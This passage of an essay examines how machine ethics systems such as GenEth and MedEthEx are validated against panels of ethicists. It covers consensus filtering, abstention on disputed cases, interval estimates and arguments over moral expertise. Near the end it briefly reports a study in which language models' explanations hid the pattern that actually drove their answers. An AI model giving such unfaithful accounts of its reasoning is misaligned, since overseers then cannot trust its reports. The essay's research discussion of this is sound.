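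The interviews improved the rules. One expert proposed a new rule for when a user complains during an exercise, and another pointed out that a principle may protect one person in a situation and not another. But the interviews were a weak test of the rules. All four experts were computer science researchers who had published on this kind of rule, and the team chose them by convenience. The last expert nearly approved the rules, but they already included the others' corrections, so this is little evidence about the original version. The team also didn't settle disagreements by counting votes. Two experts thought the consent exception protected autonomy and one thought it merely reflected a legal requirement, and the team adopted the one expert's view.

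The same team also reports a test without the experts, in which it generated 750 random situations, worked out from the rules what the robot should do in each, and found that its software complied every time. This is verification, which checks that a machine follows its rules, while the panel's job is validation, which checks that the rules are good. A robot whose rules allowed it to give a patient's records to a stranger would still pass all 750 tests if it did so.

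### A sounder panel test

Modest changes would make the 2014 test much more informative. The project ethicist's answers should not count towards the score, because that person's verdicts are already in the training set. The results can report separately how well the machine reproduces them. A second person who has not seen the learned principle should also turn the questions into duty values. If the machine answers a question differently with the two sets of values, as it could for the mildly speeding driver, the builder should report that the machine has no stable answer to that question.

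Outside ethicists should also answer blind. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* describes a useful routine in which three experts separately labelled 60 short medical cases with their difficulty and the ethical principles involved, then discussed their differences. They kept the separate labels to measure how far they had agreed before the discussion. However, one of the three had also drafted all the cases, and the 2014 panel has the same problem of mixed roles.

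Ratings can be blind too. Ramanayake and Nallur's robots produced seven different behaviours across the six cases. The researchers could have asked the ethicists to rate all seven in every case, in random order and with no mention of characters or robots. The robot's choice would then count in its favour only if it scored above the alternatives.

Scores for training and held-out questions should be reported in separate rows, because a combined score can hide a large gap between them. METHAD, by Meier and colleagues, scored 92% on training cases and 75% on held-out ones. Weighted 17 to 11, as in the 2014 questionnaire, those scores would average 85%, which is GenEth's score among outside ethicists. Beside each row, a builder should also print the agreement among the ethicists themselves and the highest score that any set of answers could have reached, since a machine that scores 85% has no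 room to improve if the limit is 85% but could gain 13 points if the limit is 98%.

Each score also needs an interval, and the obvious calculation makes it too narrow. If the 112 outside answers were independent, the 95% interval around GenEth's 85% would run from about 77% to 90%. They are not independent, because four people gave 28 answers each, and somebody who disagrees with the machine once is likely to do so again. Outside ethicist D alone accounts for seven of the 17 dissents. A simple remedy is to treat each ethicist's agreement rate as a single observation:

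1. The four rates are 89%, 89%, 86% and 75%, with an average of 85% and a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.
2. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 4 gives a standard error of 3.4 points.
3. With only four observations, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the average, or 10.8 points.

The interval is then 74% to 96%. It estimates how other ethicists like these four would have answered the same 28 questions, but does not account for the different questions the Andersons might have written. Treating each question as one observation instead gives roughly 77% to 93%. A statistical model with a separate term for each ethicist and each question can account for variation in both.

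Twenty outside ethicists who varied as much as these four would narrow the first interval to about 3 points either side of the average. About 100 held-out questions would narrow the second to about 4 points. If each ethicist answered 50 of those questions, every question would still get ten answers.

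## How leaving out disputed cases raises the score

Adding ethicists and questions makes a score more precise, but the score still covers only the questions the builder chose. The Andersons' method uses consensus cases both to learn a principle and to test it. Disputed cases are harder to match, because some ethicists will reject whatever the machine does. A test that leaves them out measures agreement only where it is easiest to reach, and it doesn't show how much of the machine's work involves disputed cases. A machine that scores 95% on consensus cases may agree with ethicists in nearly all of its work, or only in a third of it if ethicists disagree with one another about the rest.

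### The arithmetic

Let the match be the chance that the machine chooses the same action as an ethicist picked at random, and let *p* be the share of consensus cases among all the cases the machine will meet. Then

overall match = *p* × match on consensus cases + (1 − *p*) × match on disputed cases.

A builder who tests only consensus cases measures one of the three quantities on the right and has to guess the other two.

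When ethicists disagree about a case, a machine can match only some of them. Suppose 60% of ethicists would have a robot remind a patient again and 40% would have it leave him alone. The robot matches 60% of them if it issues the reminder, 40% if it doesn't, and 50% on average if it tosses a coin. In general, if a share *s* of ethicists favour the more popular action and the machine chooses that action with probability *q*, the expected match is *qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*). Because *s* is more than half, this is largest when *q* is 1, and it then equals *s*. Over many disputed cases, the machine's match therefore cannot exceed the average majority share.

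Suppose that 60% of a machine's cases are consensus cases, that it matches ethicists 95% of the time on those, and that ethicists split 60–40 on all the others. If it took the majority's side in every disputed case, its overall match would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.81. If it always took the minority's side, it would get 73%. Its builder could still advertise 95% by counting only the consensus cases. The highest possible overall match would be 91.5% if consensus cases made up 90% of the total, and 70.5% if they made up 30%.

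GenEth's results come close to this example. Dropping the 11 questions that divided the outside ethicists would have raised its rate of agreement with them from 85% to 100% without any change to the machine.

A builder can also hide disagreement without dropping any cases, by counting only the majority's answer as right. A machine could then score 100% on cases that split 60–40, although four in ten ethicists would reject each of its choices.

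### What filtering does to published scores

Medical researchers call a similar effect spectrum bias, which David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described in 1978. A diagnostic test looks better when researchers try it only on people who are plainly ill and people who are plainly well. In one early study, a blood test for the protein CEA was positive in 35 of 36 patients with advanced bowel cancer, but it later proved to miss many early cancers, the ones doctors most want to find. In 1999 Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues compared 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. The diagnostic odds ratio, which measures how well a test separates the ill from the well, was about three times as high in studies that compared known patients with a separate healthy group as in studies of the mix of patients doctors actually see. Moral cases differ in that nothing comparable to a biopsy, which can eventually show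 whether a borderline patient had cancer, can settle a disputed dilemma.

Builders of moral benchmarks for language models often deliberately select clear cases. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples that test whether a model can predict ordinary people's moral judgments. They avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing, had several workers relabel each example, and discarded examples with low agreement. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Clear cases suited their aim of testing basic moral knowledge. The consensus still reflected the views of particular people. The workers came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and annotators in India gave the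 expected answer to 93.9% of the everyday-morality questions.

People may still disagree about a case that passes such a filter. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) chose 500 ETHICS items whose answers seemed to depend on moral considerations, and had three people judge each one afresh. Any two of them gave the same verdict only 88% of the time. If all three answered every item, they were unanimous on about 82% and split two to one on the rest. Three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority on 88% to 89% of the items. This scoring gives a model full credit for siding with two people against one. A model that always sided with the majority would score 100% but agree with an individual annotator only about 94% of the time.

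*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) presents *MoralChoice*, a survey of 28 language models that reports results for clear and ambiguous cases separately. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 1,142 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. They removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios, then any that annotators found ambiguous, which left 687. They also assembled 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who asks to die.

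Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But seven models had firm preferences in the ambiguous scenarios too, typically choosing one action about 80% of the time. They included GPT-4 and a version of Claude Instant, the only two models that consistently chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios. A test of only clear scenarios would have ranked these two at the top without showing that they also took sides where people disagree. However, Scherrer and colleagues decided themselves which scenarios were ambiguous, so nobody knows how evenly people would split on them.

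*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,618 dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit forum, with 51,776 human verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", into five bands by the size of the majority. It asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, then compared the shares that were "acceptable". The models came close to people where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap was about 34 percentage points for the GPT models and 30 for a pool of several models. The models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar contrast for decisions about allocating scarce resources, where models look aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones.

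This gap differs from the match in the formula. When people split evenly, a model that always answers "acceptable" has a gap of 50 points, yet it matches half of them, the most any model could. A model that answered at random would match just as many people and have no gap. The gap matters more for a chatbot that is supposed to convey the range of opinion than for a robot that has to choose one action.

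The five bands do show how quickly a filter raises the ceiling for a machine that gives one verdict. Using the midpoint of each band as its average majority share gives these figures:

| Dilemmas the builder keeps | Share of the 1,618 | Highest possible match with an individual |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 75% |
| Majority of at least 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of at least 70% | 60% | 85% |
| Majority of at least 80% | 40% | 90% |
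| Majority of at least 90% | 20% | 95% |

The 95% rule that Hendrycks and colleagues applied to their Reddit stories would keep roughly a tenth of these dilemmas. The bands are almost equal in size, so they do not show how common each level of disagreement is in ordinary life.

Some apparent disagreement is only carelessness, so the true ceiling is a little higher than the one calculated from raw votes. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this using data from people who labelled the same item twice. When online comments had divided annotators almost evenly, people who saw a comment again changed their label 29% of the time. After the correction, a six-to-four split among ten people over whether a comment was toxic became about two to one.

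They then imagined a perfect classifier that always gives the majority's label, and scored it against individuals' corrected labels:

| Task | Accuracy of the perfect classifier |
|---|---|
| Choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence | 99.7% |
| Naming the object in a photograph | 91.1% |
| Rating the adult content of a web page | 79.5% |
| Judging the credibility of an article | 62.6% |

The perfect classifier would score 100% on all four by the usual method, which compares a classifier with the majority's label. The last of the four figures comes from only 50 articles. The toxic comment task used ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There the perfect classifier's score fell from 1 to 0.73. These tasks are older and simpler than ethical dilemmas, but they suggest that disagreement matters little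 for questions of fact and a great deal for questions of judgment.

### The case for testing only consensus cases

Most of this would be irrelevant if, as the Andersons hold, machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where several writers on machine ethics answer critics of the field, the Andersons recommend keeping people in the loop "when the ethics is not agreed upon". If a machine follows this rule, every case it decides is a consensus case, so *p* is 1 for its decisions and the consensus score is the overall score. Disputed cases don't belong in its test, because it would not decide them. A low score on them would not reveal a fault either, since no ethicist could score above the majority's share.

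The Andersons also expect such a machine to have plenty to do, because they predict more consensus about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other. The benchmarks do not refute this prediction, since their scenarios mostly concern people's conduct, but the Andersons' only measurements supporting it come from one small panel. A builder could test it by giving half a panel a dilemma about a nurse deciding whether to report a missed pill, and the other half the same dilemma with a robot in the nurse's place. A few dozen such pairs would show whether people agree more when the agent is a machine. They might agree less, because some ethicists may object to a robot making the decision at all.

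### Recognising a disputed case

A single domain can contain both agreed and disputed cases, so keeping machines out of contested domains is not enough. Ethicists will presumably agree that a car should take over from a driver who is about to hit a pedestrian, but they may well disagree about whether it should take over from one who is slightly over the speed limit. The car cannot consult a panel of ethicists on the road, so to follow the Andersons' rule it has to recognise disputed cases and abstain from deciding them.

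In the scheme that Anderson and Anderson describe, the robot may take any of the actions that GenEth's principle ranks highest, so a tie does not lead it to ask for help.

A tie between two actions is a poor sign that ethicists disagree about them. The driving principle uses whole-number duty values to rank or tie every possible pair of actions. It may tie two actions because nobody has supplied a case that separates them, and it can give a definite answer where ethicists divide, as it probably does for the mildly speeding driver. The program also has no examples from which to learn where ethicists disagree, since it learns only from cases on which they are supposed to agree.

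Anderson and Anderson would attach a majority-based certainty to each clause, so one possible remedy is for a machine to abstain when the deciding clause's certainty is below some threshold. This would help where a clause came from a contested verdict, but a clause covers more than the cases that produced it. The speed clause comes from the case of the driver who is far over the limit, on which ethicists would probably be unanimous. It would therefore have high certainty, and the car would take control from the mildly speeding driver with the same certainty.

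The opposite error is also possible. Suppose ethicists split 60–40 over the verdict in MedEthEx's rumour case. Under the clause behind that verdict, a health-care worker should also accept a partly autonomous refusal of a treatment that would do no good. Nobody would dispute that answer, but a machine with a threshold above 60% would pass this second case to a person.

A 2022 blog post, *Won't Predict via Disagreement*, describes another approach, a classifier that predicts each annotator's label separately and raises a "won't predict" flag when the predicted labels differ. GenEth could do the same by learning one principle from each ethicist's verdicts and passing a case to a person when the principles conflict. It would then flag the rumour case if one ethicist would accept the refusal and another would try again. It would miss disagreements that the training cases had not revealed.

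Language models might also predict disagreement directly. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 stories that had split Reddit users, and checked whether three models were less certain about these than about clear ones. The models scored 56%, 58% and 69% on the ranking measure that Gordon and colleagues used, where guessing scores 50%. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do much better.

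Russo and colleagues got a more promising result by prompting models with values that people had mentioned when explaining their verdicts on similar topics. The gap in the most divided dilemmas fell from 31 points to 5. A machine that can predict how people will split can abstain when the split is close. But the values came from the same collection of dilemmas, so the method needs a test on new ones.

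Evaluations that force an answer cannot measure abstention. Scherrer and colleagues instructed the models they tested not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot", because they wanted to know which action each model preferred. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 still refused relatively often in the ambiguous scenarios. In the clear ones, only PaLM 2 refused, about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence that models can refuse more often when a scenario is ambiguous, even without being trained to do so.

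Sometimes a machine cannot abstain without taking one of the disputed actions. In the driving dilemma, a car that declines to decide leaves the driver in control, which is one of the two options. A care robot that passes a patient's refusal to a nurse has notified someone, and the ethicists may disagree about whether it should. The builder therefore has to ask ethicists what the machine should do when it abstains, and they may not agree on that either.

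### Testing abstention

A test of abstention needs disputed cases, because a machine would lose nothing by never abstaining if every case were a consensus case. For each case, the builder records whether the ethicists agree and whether the machine decides or abstains. The machine fails if it decides a disputed case or abstains when the ethicists agree.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. Take 100 cases, 60 of them consensus cases where the machine matches ethicists 95% of the time, and 40 disputed cases where it sides with a 60% majority:

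| What the machine passes to a person | Cases it decides | Disputed cases among them | Match on the cases it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 81% |
| 36 cases chosen at random | 64 | about 26 | 81% |
| 30 disputed cases and 29 consensus cases | 41 | 10 | 86% |
| 30 disputed cases and 6 consensus cases | 64 | 10 | 90% |
| All 40 disputed cases and nothing else | 60 | 0 | 95% |

Abstaining at random does not improve the match. The third row shows roughly what a machine could achieve if it recognised disputes as well as the best model Hendrycks and colleagues tested, assuming its uncertainty follows a bell curve of the same width for disputed and consensus cases. To abstain on three-quarters of the disputed cases, it would also have to abstain on about half of the consensus cases. Only the last row reaches the 95% that a consensus-only test would report, so the Andersons' reply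 justifies that figure only for a machine that abstains perfectly.

A machine can also raise its score by leaving hard cases undecided. If it decided one obvious case correctly and left the other 99 undecided, it would score 100% on the cases it decided. The builder therefore has to report how many cases the machine decides, and a care home has to consider how many interruptions from undecided cases its nurses can handle.

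### Reporting the cases left out

A builder can estimate *p* only by sampling the machine's real work. Cases from textbooks or from the builder's imagination will not do, because nobody knows how often they arise. Suppose a builder draws 210 cases at random from a care robot's records and counts a case as a consensus case if at least 80% of the ethicists agree. With the same rates as in the example, the report would contain these figures:

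| What the builder reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases excluded because the description was unclear | 10 of 210 |
| Consensus cases among the rest | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Match on consensus cases when the machine must always decide | 95% |
| Match on all 200 cases when the machine must always decide | 81% |
| Disputed cases the machine passed on | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Consensus cases the machine passed on | 12 of 120 (10%) |
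| Match on the 128 cases it decided | 90% |

The first row needs an explanation of each exclusion. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and argues that simply minimising it is likely to conceal these sources. An unclear case description is a fault in the data, which the builder can usually fix before asking again. If ethicists understand a case the same way and still disagree, it has to stay in the count.

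Even with 200 cases, the estimate of *p* is rough. The 95% interval around 60% is about 53% to 67%, which puts the overall match between about 79% and 83% if the other figures hold. The builder should also show the results for more than one threshold, because a stricter definition of consensus raises the score and lowers *p*.

One group of ethicists should sort the cases and another should score the machine. If the same people do both, a case they agreed on by chance counts as a consensus case and then as an easy match. The sorting also needs repeating from time to time, because the Andersons' rule refers to consensus "at present" and a machine may stay in use long after ethicists have changed their minds.

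## What agreement with ethicists shows

Suppose a builder avoids all the problems described so far by testing the machine on new cases, having outside ethicists answer them blind, and keeping the disputed cases in the count. If the machine still matches the ethicists on 95% of the cases where they agree, the builder will want to conclude that it is ethical.

In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say that an ethical machine makes ethical decisions and acts on them, but lacks the qualities that allow people to be held morally responsible. They want the people who designed and built the machine to be blamed for its mistakes. They therefore need to show only that the machine's choices are right. Even this does not follow from a high score unless ethicists are usually right when they agree and the machine does more than repeat their judgments.

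### A principle tested on its own source

GenEth's perfect match with the project ethicist is the clearest example of a program reproducing the judgment it was trained on. It learned from this person's verdicts and was then tested against the same person's verdicts. Someone with terrible but consistent judgment could train a program that passed such a test.

Held-out cases can expose a program that has only memorised old answers, but they cannot reveal a mistake the ethicist makes consistently. If the project ethicist had believed that a doctor should keep arguing with the patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, MedEthEx would have learned to challenge some fully autonomous refusals, and the same ethicist would have marked its new answers correct.

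Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply this objection to any system that gets its values from human data. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it replied with similar ones. Tay would have scored well if Microsoft had tested it against those users. Kim and colleagues conclude that a builder needs independently defensible principles to judge the training data, and that extracting those principles from the same data would be "viciously circular". They doubt that replacing the public with professional philosophers solves the problem, because philosophers have biases too.

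The Andersons answer by appealing to reflective equilibrium. In Rawls's method, no judgment or principle is a fixed starting point, and each gains support by fitting the rest, like the answers in a crossword. This circularity need not be vicious, but the method has to work in both directions, so that a convincing principle can sometimes persuade a person to give up a verdict. The Andersons' programs adjust only the principle, until it fits every verdict. Anderson and colleagues likewise describe changing the principle when a new case contradicts it, but they do not describe an ethicist withdrawing a verdict because it conflicts with the principle. Without such withdrawals, the method works in only one direction, from the ethicist's verdicts to the principle.

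Anderson and colleagues also have standards that do not depend on the project ethicist. They list four marks of a good ethical theory:

- It is consistent, so it never calls the same action both right and wrong in the same circumstances.
- It is complete, so it gives an answer in any dilemma.
- It is practical, so people can follow it.
- It agrees with the intuition of expert ethicists.

They had earlier written a program called Jeremy, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, which calculates the action likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. Its user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel and how likely this is. Jeremy converts the estimates into numbers, multiplies them and adds up the results. Anderson and colleagues judge that the theory behind it is consistent and complete and can be made practical, but that most ethicists think it fails the fourth mark.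 For example, the theory could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

The Andersons therefore used agreement with intuition to decide which theory to reject. MedEthEx's training guarantees that it meets this criterion on the cases it learned from, so the other three criteria are a fairer test. Its principle falls short on one of them, completeness, because it cannot choose between preventing severe harm and greatly improving a patient's life.

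### Five opinions or one

Outside ethicists break the circle if they reach their verdicts separately. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each member of a group is more often right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is more reliable than any one member. Five judges who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority about 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

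Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. The middle row below assumes that on half the questions all five take their answer from a shared source, such as a textbook, that is right 80% of the time, and that they judge the other half independently:

| How the five judges reach their answers | Majority is right | Panel is unanimous | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 94% | 33% | 99.9% |
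| From a shared source half the time | 87% | 66% | 85% |
| Always from a shared source | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The last column matters most to the Andersons because their method relies on consensus. Unanimity is almost conclusive evidence when the judges are independent. When they share a source, unanimous answers are more common but much less informative, because most of them come from the source.

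Ethicists read the same casebooks, study under the same teachers and learn the same standard examples. The order of the questions can also push a whole panel toward the same answers.

The 2014 results give a rough check. The four outside ethicists sided with GenEth in 85% of their answers. If each had sided with it 85% of the time on every question, independently of the others, their answers would have divided differently:

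| Split among the four outside ethicists | Expected number of questions | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 14 | 17 |
| 3–1 | 11 | 5 |
| 2–2 | 3 | 6 |

There were more unanimous questions and more ties than expected, so the dissents were concentrated on particular questions. The simplest explanation is that some questions were easy for everyone and others were hard for everyone. If so, a single reliability figure, such as the 80% in the example, describes neither kind. A majority of ethicists is most trustworthy on the easy questions, where a builder needs it least, and may be little better than chance on the hard ones.

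### Whether ethicists know better than other people

Under Condorcet's result, a majority is also less reliable than a single judge when each judge is right less than half the time. If five independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 32% of the time. Ethicists' agreement is therefore evidence of the right answer only if each of them does better than chance. The builder has a reason to prefer their judgment to the public's only if it is more accurate.

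Philosophers disagree about whether anybody is a moral expert in this sense. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath of Princeton University examines the problem this raises for moral realism, the view that moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If moral realism is true, some people should be better than others at finding those answers, and relying on them should be as sensible as relying on a geographer. Yet deferring to someone else's moral judgment seems odd. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert titled *Sarah McGrath*, she describes a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is immoral. It would not seem odd if he had turned left because she has a better sense of direction.

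McGrath distinguishes impure from pure deference. In impure deference, one person relies on another's moral opinion because the other knows more facts or has less at stake. She recalls Montaigne's suggestion of stopping a passing stranger to judge a quarrel. In pure deference, both people have the same facts and neither is biased, but one defers to the other because the other is better at moral judgment.

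Much of the Andersons' case for ethicists relies on impure deference. They point out, for example, that someone who comments on another person's dilemma has less at stake, but this is also true of a passing stranger. To justify a panel of professionals, they need pure deference, which is the kind that seems odd. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that it seems odd for the same reason as deferring to an equal, as when one of two equally good mathematicians simply accepts the other's answer. If ordinary people are usually ethicists' equals in moral matters, a machine's agreement with ethicists has no special authority.

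McGrath thinks pure moral deference is no worse in principle than deference about physics, but she worries that moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but the builder of an ethical machine has no comparable record of which ethicists have been right. Some philosophers reply that people can recognize good advice by its effects on the lives of those who follow it. A care home could check whether patients do better after a robot follows an ethicist's advice, but that would not settle whether a doctor should accept a patient's refusal of treatment when the patient will die without it.

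The philosopher David Archard raises a different doubt, arguing that modern moral philosophers ultimately base their theories on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and use. Philosophers may have the limited skill of developing a full set of moral judgments from it, but they have no separate source of moral knowledge. If he is right, the Andersons could still use GenEth for its purpose of making common verdicts precise and consistent, but those verdicts would be the evidence, and the ethicists would only be organising it. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects Archard's argument. In a later seminar, *On Moral Experts*, Gordon defends the narrower claim that some moral philosophers are experts in the full sense and others are not, which is little help to a builder who has to choose five of them.

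Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that moral philosophers have moral expertise. People facing an important moral decision often spend days gathering facts, comparing similar cases, looking for their own biases and talking to people they respect. They expect this to improve their judgement, and afterwards they usually believe it has. Moral philosophers prepare in the same way for longer, with training in arguments and theories, a literature to consult and colleagues who criticise their drafts. If a few days of preparation make an ordinary person more reliable, years of it should do the same for a philosopher. Lohmar accepts that philosophers probably have biases, but thinks they are unlikely to have special ones strong enough to cancel these advantages. He does not claim that they are as reliable as engineers or doctors.

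The argument is persuasive for an ethicist who has worked on a question. It supports the 2014 panel much less, because those ethicists answered multiple-choice questions about brief descriptions, such as a driver who is "mildly exceeding" the speed limit. Such answers involve little of the preparation that makes Lohmar's philosophers reliable.

Giving ethicists time to prepare would help, but one of Lohmar's advantages, criticism from colleagues, conflicts with independence. It may make each ethicist more reliable, but it also makes their judgments more alike. If discussion led all five to one shared answer, that answer would have to be right more than 94% of the time to beat the majority of five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time. The builder can avoid this conflict by letting the ethicists read and think for as long as they like, then collecting their answers before they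 confer.

The expertise defence of philosophers' judgments often relies on an analogy with physics, where the public's mistakes don't make anyone distrust physicists. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* defends this kind of argument. The argument answers the experiments on lay people, but not the ones that found similar effects in philosophers.

Cholbi also objects that nobody can identify moral experts without relying on a moral theory. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total consequences, will think ethicists are mistaken if they respect a patient's fatal refusal of treatment, and a follower of Kant will think the same of ethicists who override it. The Andersons use experts' intuitions to choose between theories, but if Cholbi is right, they already need something of a theory to choose the experts. A builder can reduce this second circularity by choosing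 ethicists from several schools and keeping only the cases on which they agree. Their agreement is also less likely to come from a shared source, because they start from opposed theories.

### From what ethicists think to what people ought to do

Kim and colleagues also object that a fact about people's opinions, such as "Many people find deception to be unethical", cannot establish a moral claim, such as "Lying is unethical". They hold that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought".

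The Andersons could reply that their premises are not purely factual. The verdict in the antibiotic case, that the doctor ought to accept the refusal, is a moral claim. MedEthEx generalises from several particular claims about what people ought to do, so even if it generalises badly, it does not derive a moral conclusion from facts alone.

The gap returns when somebody asks why the antibiotic verdict is correct. Answering that ethicists agree on it requires another premise, that whatever ethicists agree on is probably right. Kim and colleagues foresee a similar move, adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, and reply that this premise needs its own justification. For ethicists, the justification would be their expertise. Anyone who accepts Lohmar's argument therefore already has the missing premise, and people who reject it would not trust a panel of ethicists anyway. On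 this reading, the objection adds little to the dispute about expertise.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, want to avoid both disputes by deriving rules from the idea of acting for a reason. They argue that every action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Anyone who thinks certain reasons justify an action must accept that they justify it for everybody. An action is therefore unethical if the reasons for it would no longer hold once everybody with those reasons acted the same way.

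Take a shopper who steals a watch because he would like one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, the shop would lock up its watches and nobody could get away with it. In symbols, let *C* be the reasons, *A* the action and *a* the person. The plan passes only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ),

where P means that something is physically possible and ◇ means that the person can rationally believe it. Put in words, the person must be able to believe that he could still do this, for these reasons, in a world where everyone with the same reasons did it too. The shopper cannot believe that. Hooker and Kim add two further principles. One forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent, and the other requires choosing whichever of the remaining actions produces the most good.

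Hooker and Kim apply this to a case from the Andersons' work on medication reminders. A patient refuses a medicine that would only make him more comfortable, and the robot must decide whether to notify the overseer. For harm, benefit and autonomy, the values are (0, 1, −2) for notifying and (0, −1, 2) for not notifying, and the Andersons' answer is not to notify. Hooker and Kim disagree. The patient may prefer that nobody finds out, but that is only a preference, and telling the overseer does not prevent him from doing anything he planned to do, so it does not violate his autonomy. Since Hooker and Kim assume that notifying does more good, their principles favour it. If notifying led the institution to withdraw some of the patient's privileges, the principles would require his informed consent beforehand.

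An Ethical Turing Test that used the Andersons' answers would mark this as a mistake. Hooker and Kim would reply that the answer key is wrong, and they report finding no justification for it in Buchanan and Brock's book beyond the authors' expert opinion. The test cannot settle this dispute because the two sides disagree about what autonomy is.

Hooker and Kim's method does not escape intuition as completely as they hope. They describe an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to an appointment with his boss. If his reasons mention the boss and the appointment, the plan passes, because such situations are rare and the city would tolerate them. It fails only if his reason is that he badly wants to be on time. Hooker and Kim argue that the general reason is his real one, but a person still has to work that out. Their definition of autonomy also seems to imply that secretly reading somebody's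 diary does not violate the owner's autonomy, and a philosopher who found that absurd would be using intuition to test the definition.

They rely on intuition against the Andersons too. They imagine a company that gives false evidence to send an innocent manager to prison, which benefits 10,000 other people. They say that to condemn this, the Andersons would have to give the violation of her autonomy a value of −10,001. The example works only because readers already feel that imprisoning her is wrong. They also misjudge the learned principle, which does not add up scores. In MedEthEx, one action is preferable to another if it is better on autonomy by at least 3, regardless of how the two compare on harm and benefit, so a violation that large would outweigh any benefit without needing a value of −10,001.

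Hooker and Kim also object that their opponents rely on ethicists, whose intuitions they say are no better than other people's. They support this with a review of how ethicists behave, though they admit in a footnote that it does not directly study ethicists' intuitions. The 2021 paper instead cites experiments on ethicists' judgments, which are better evidence. It also limits machine learning to finding out facts, such as whether people would still believe lies if everyone lied, and takes its moral principles from philosophy. Kim and colleagues do not defend the principles they chose. Until someone does, a sceptic can ask why a machine should follow them, which is the question Kim and colleagues raise about following ethicists.

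### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2007 the Andersons wanted to compare the ethicists' principles with the machine's, but the 2014 questionnaire collected only choices of action.

An ethicist and a machine can agree on most cases while following different rules. Of the three rules that fit MedEthEx's training cases, one ranks harm below lost benefit and another ranks it above. An ethicist who held the first rule and a machine that followed the second would still give the same answer in 16 of the 18 cases (89%).

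A defender of the test can reply that a patient cares what the robot does, and that a wrong reason will eventually lead to a wrong choice in another case. Builders can look for such cases by changing one fact at a time. If a machine accepts a patient's refusal because the decision is fully autonomous, its answer should change if the patient is confused and in danger, but not if the patient is rich. Comparing cases this way tests the machine's reasons without asking for them, but it works best in a small dilemma, because nobody can try every change of fact in a hospital.

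Language models can also state their reasons, which researchers can grade directly. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a list of points that experts think good reasoning should include or avoid. The lists contain more than 23,000 points in all, such as noticing who is affected, weighing a conflict between two considerations and giving advice the person can act on. A separate set of 150 examples tests whether a model can reason within each of five ethical theories. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they reasoned about these scenarios.

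This kind of grading makes disputed cases usable. Two ethicists may disagree about whether a doctor should challenge the patient who believes a false rumour, and still agree that a good answer must mention the rumour. But people write the lists, so the questions about independence and expertise now apply to the items on them. A model can also raise its score by mentioning everything that might matter, unless the list penalises irrelevant remarks.

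In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a programme for testing moral competence, which they define as giving appropriate moral answers because of the considerations that matter morally. One obstacle, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce the look of moral reasoning from its training text. They suggest testing models on unusual cases in which a familiar pattern would mislead. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A competent answer might discuss what it means for the child's grandfather to also be the biological father, but it should not object on grounds of incest, which the case resembles only superficially.

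Stated reasons may also differ from the ones that produced the choice. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. GenEth has an advantage here because the clause that ranks one action above another determines the choice. A builder could ask ethicists which duty decided each case for them and compare their answers with the clause.

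### Verifying the design

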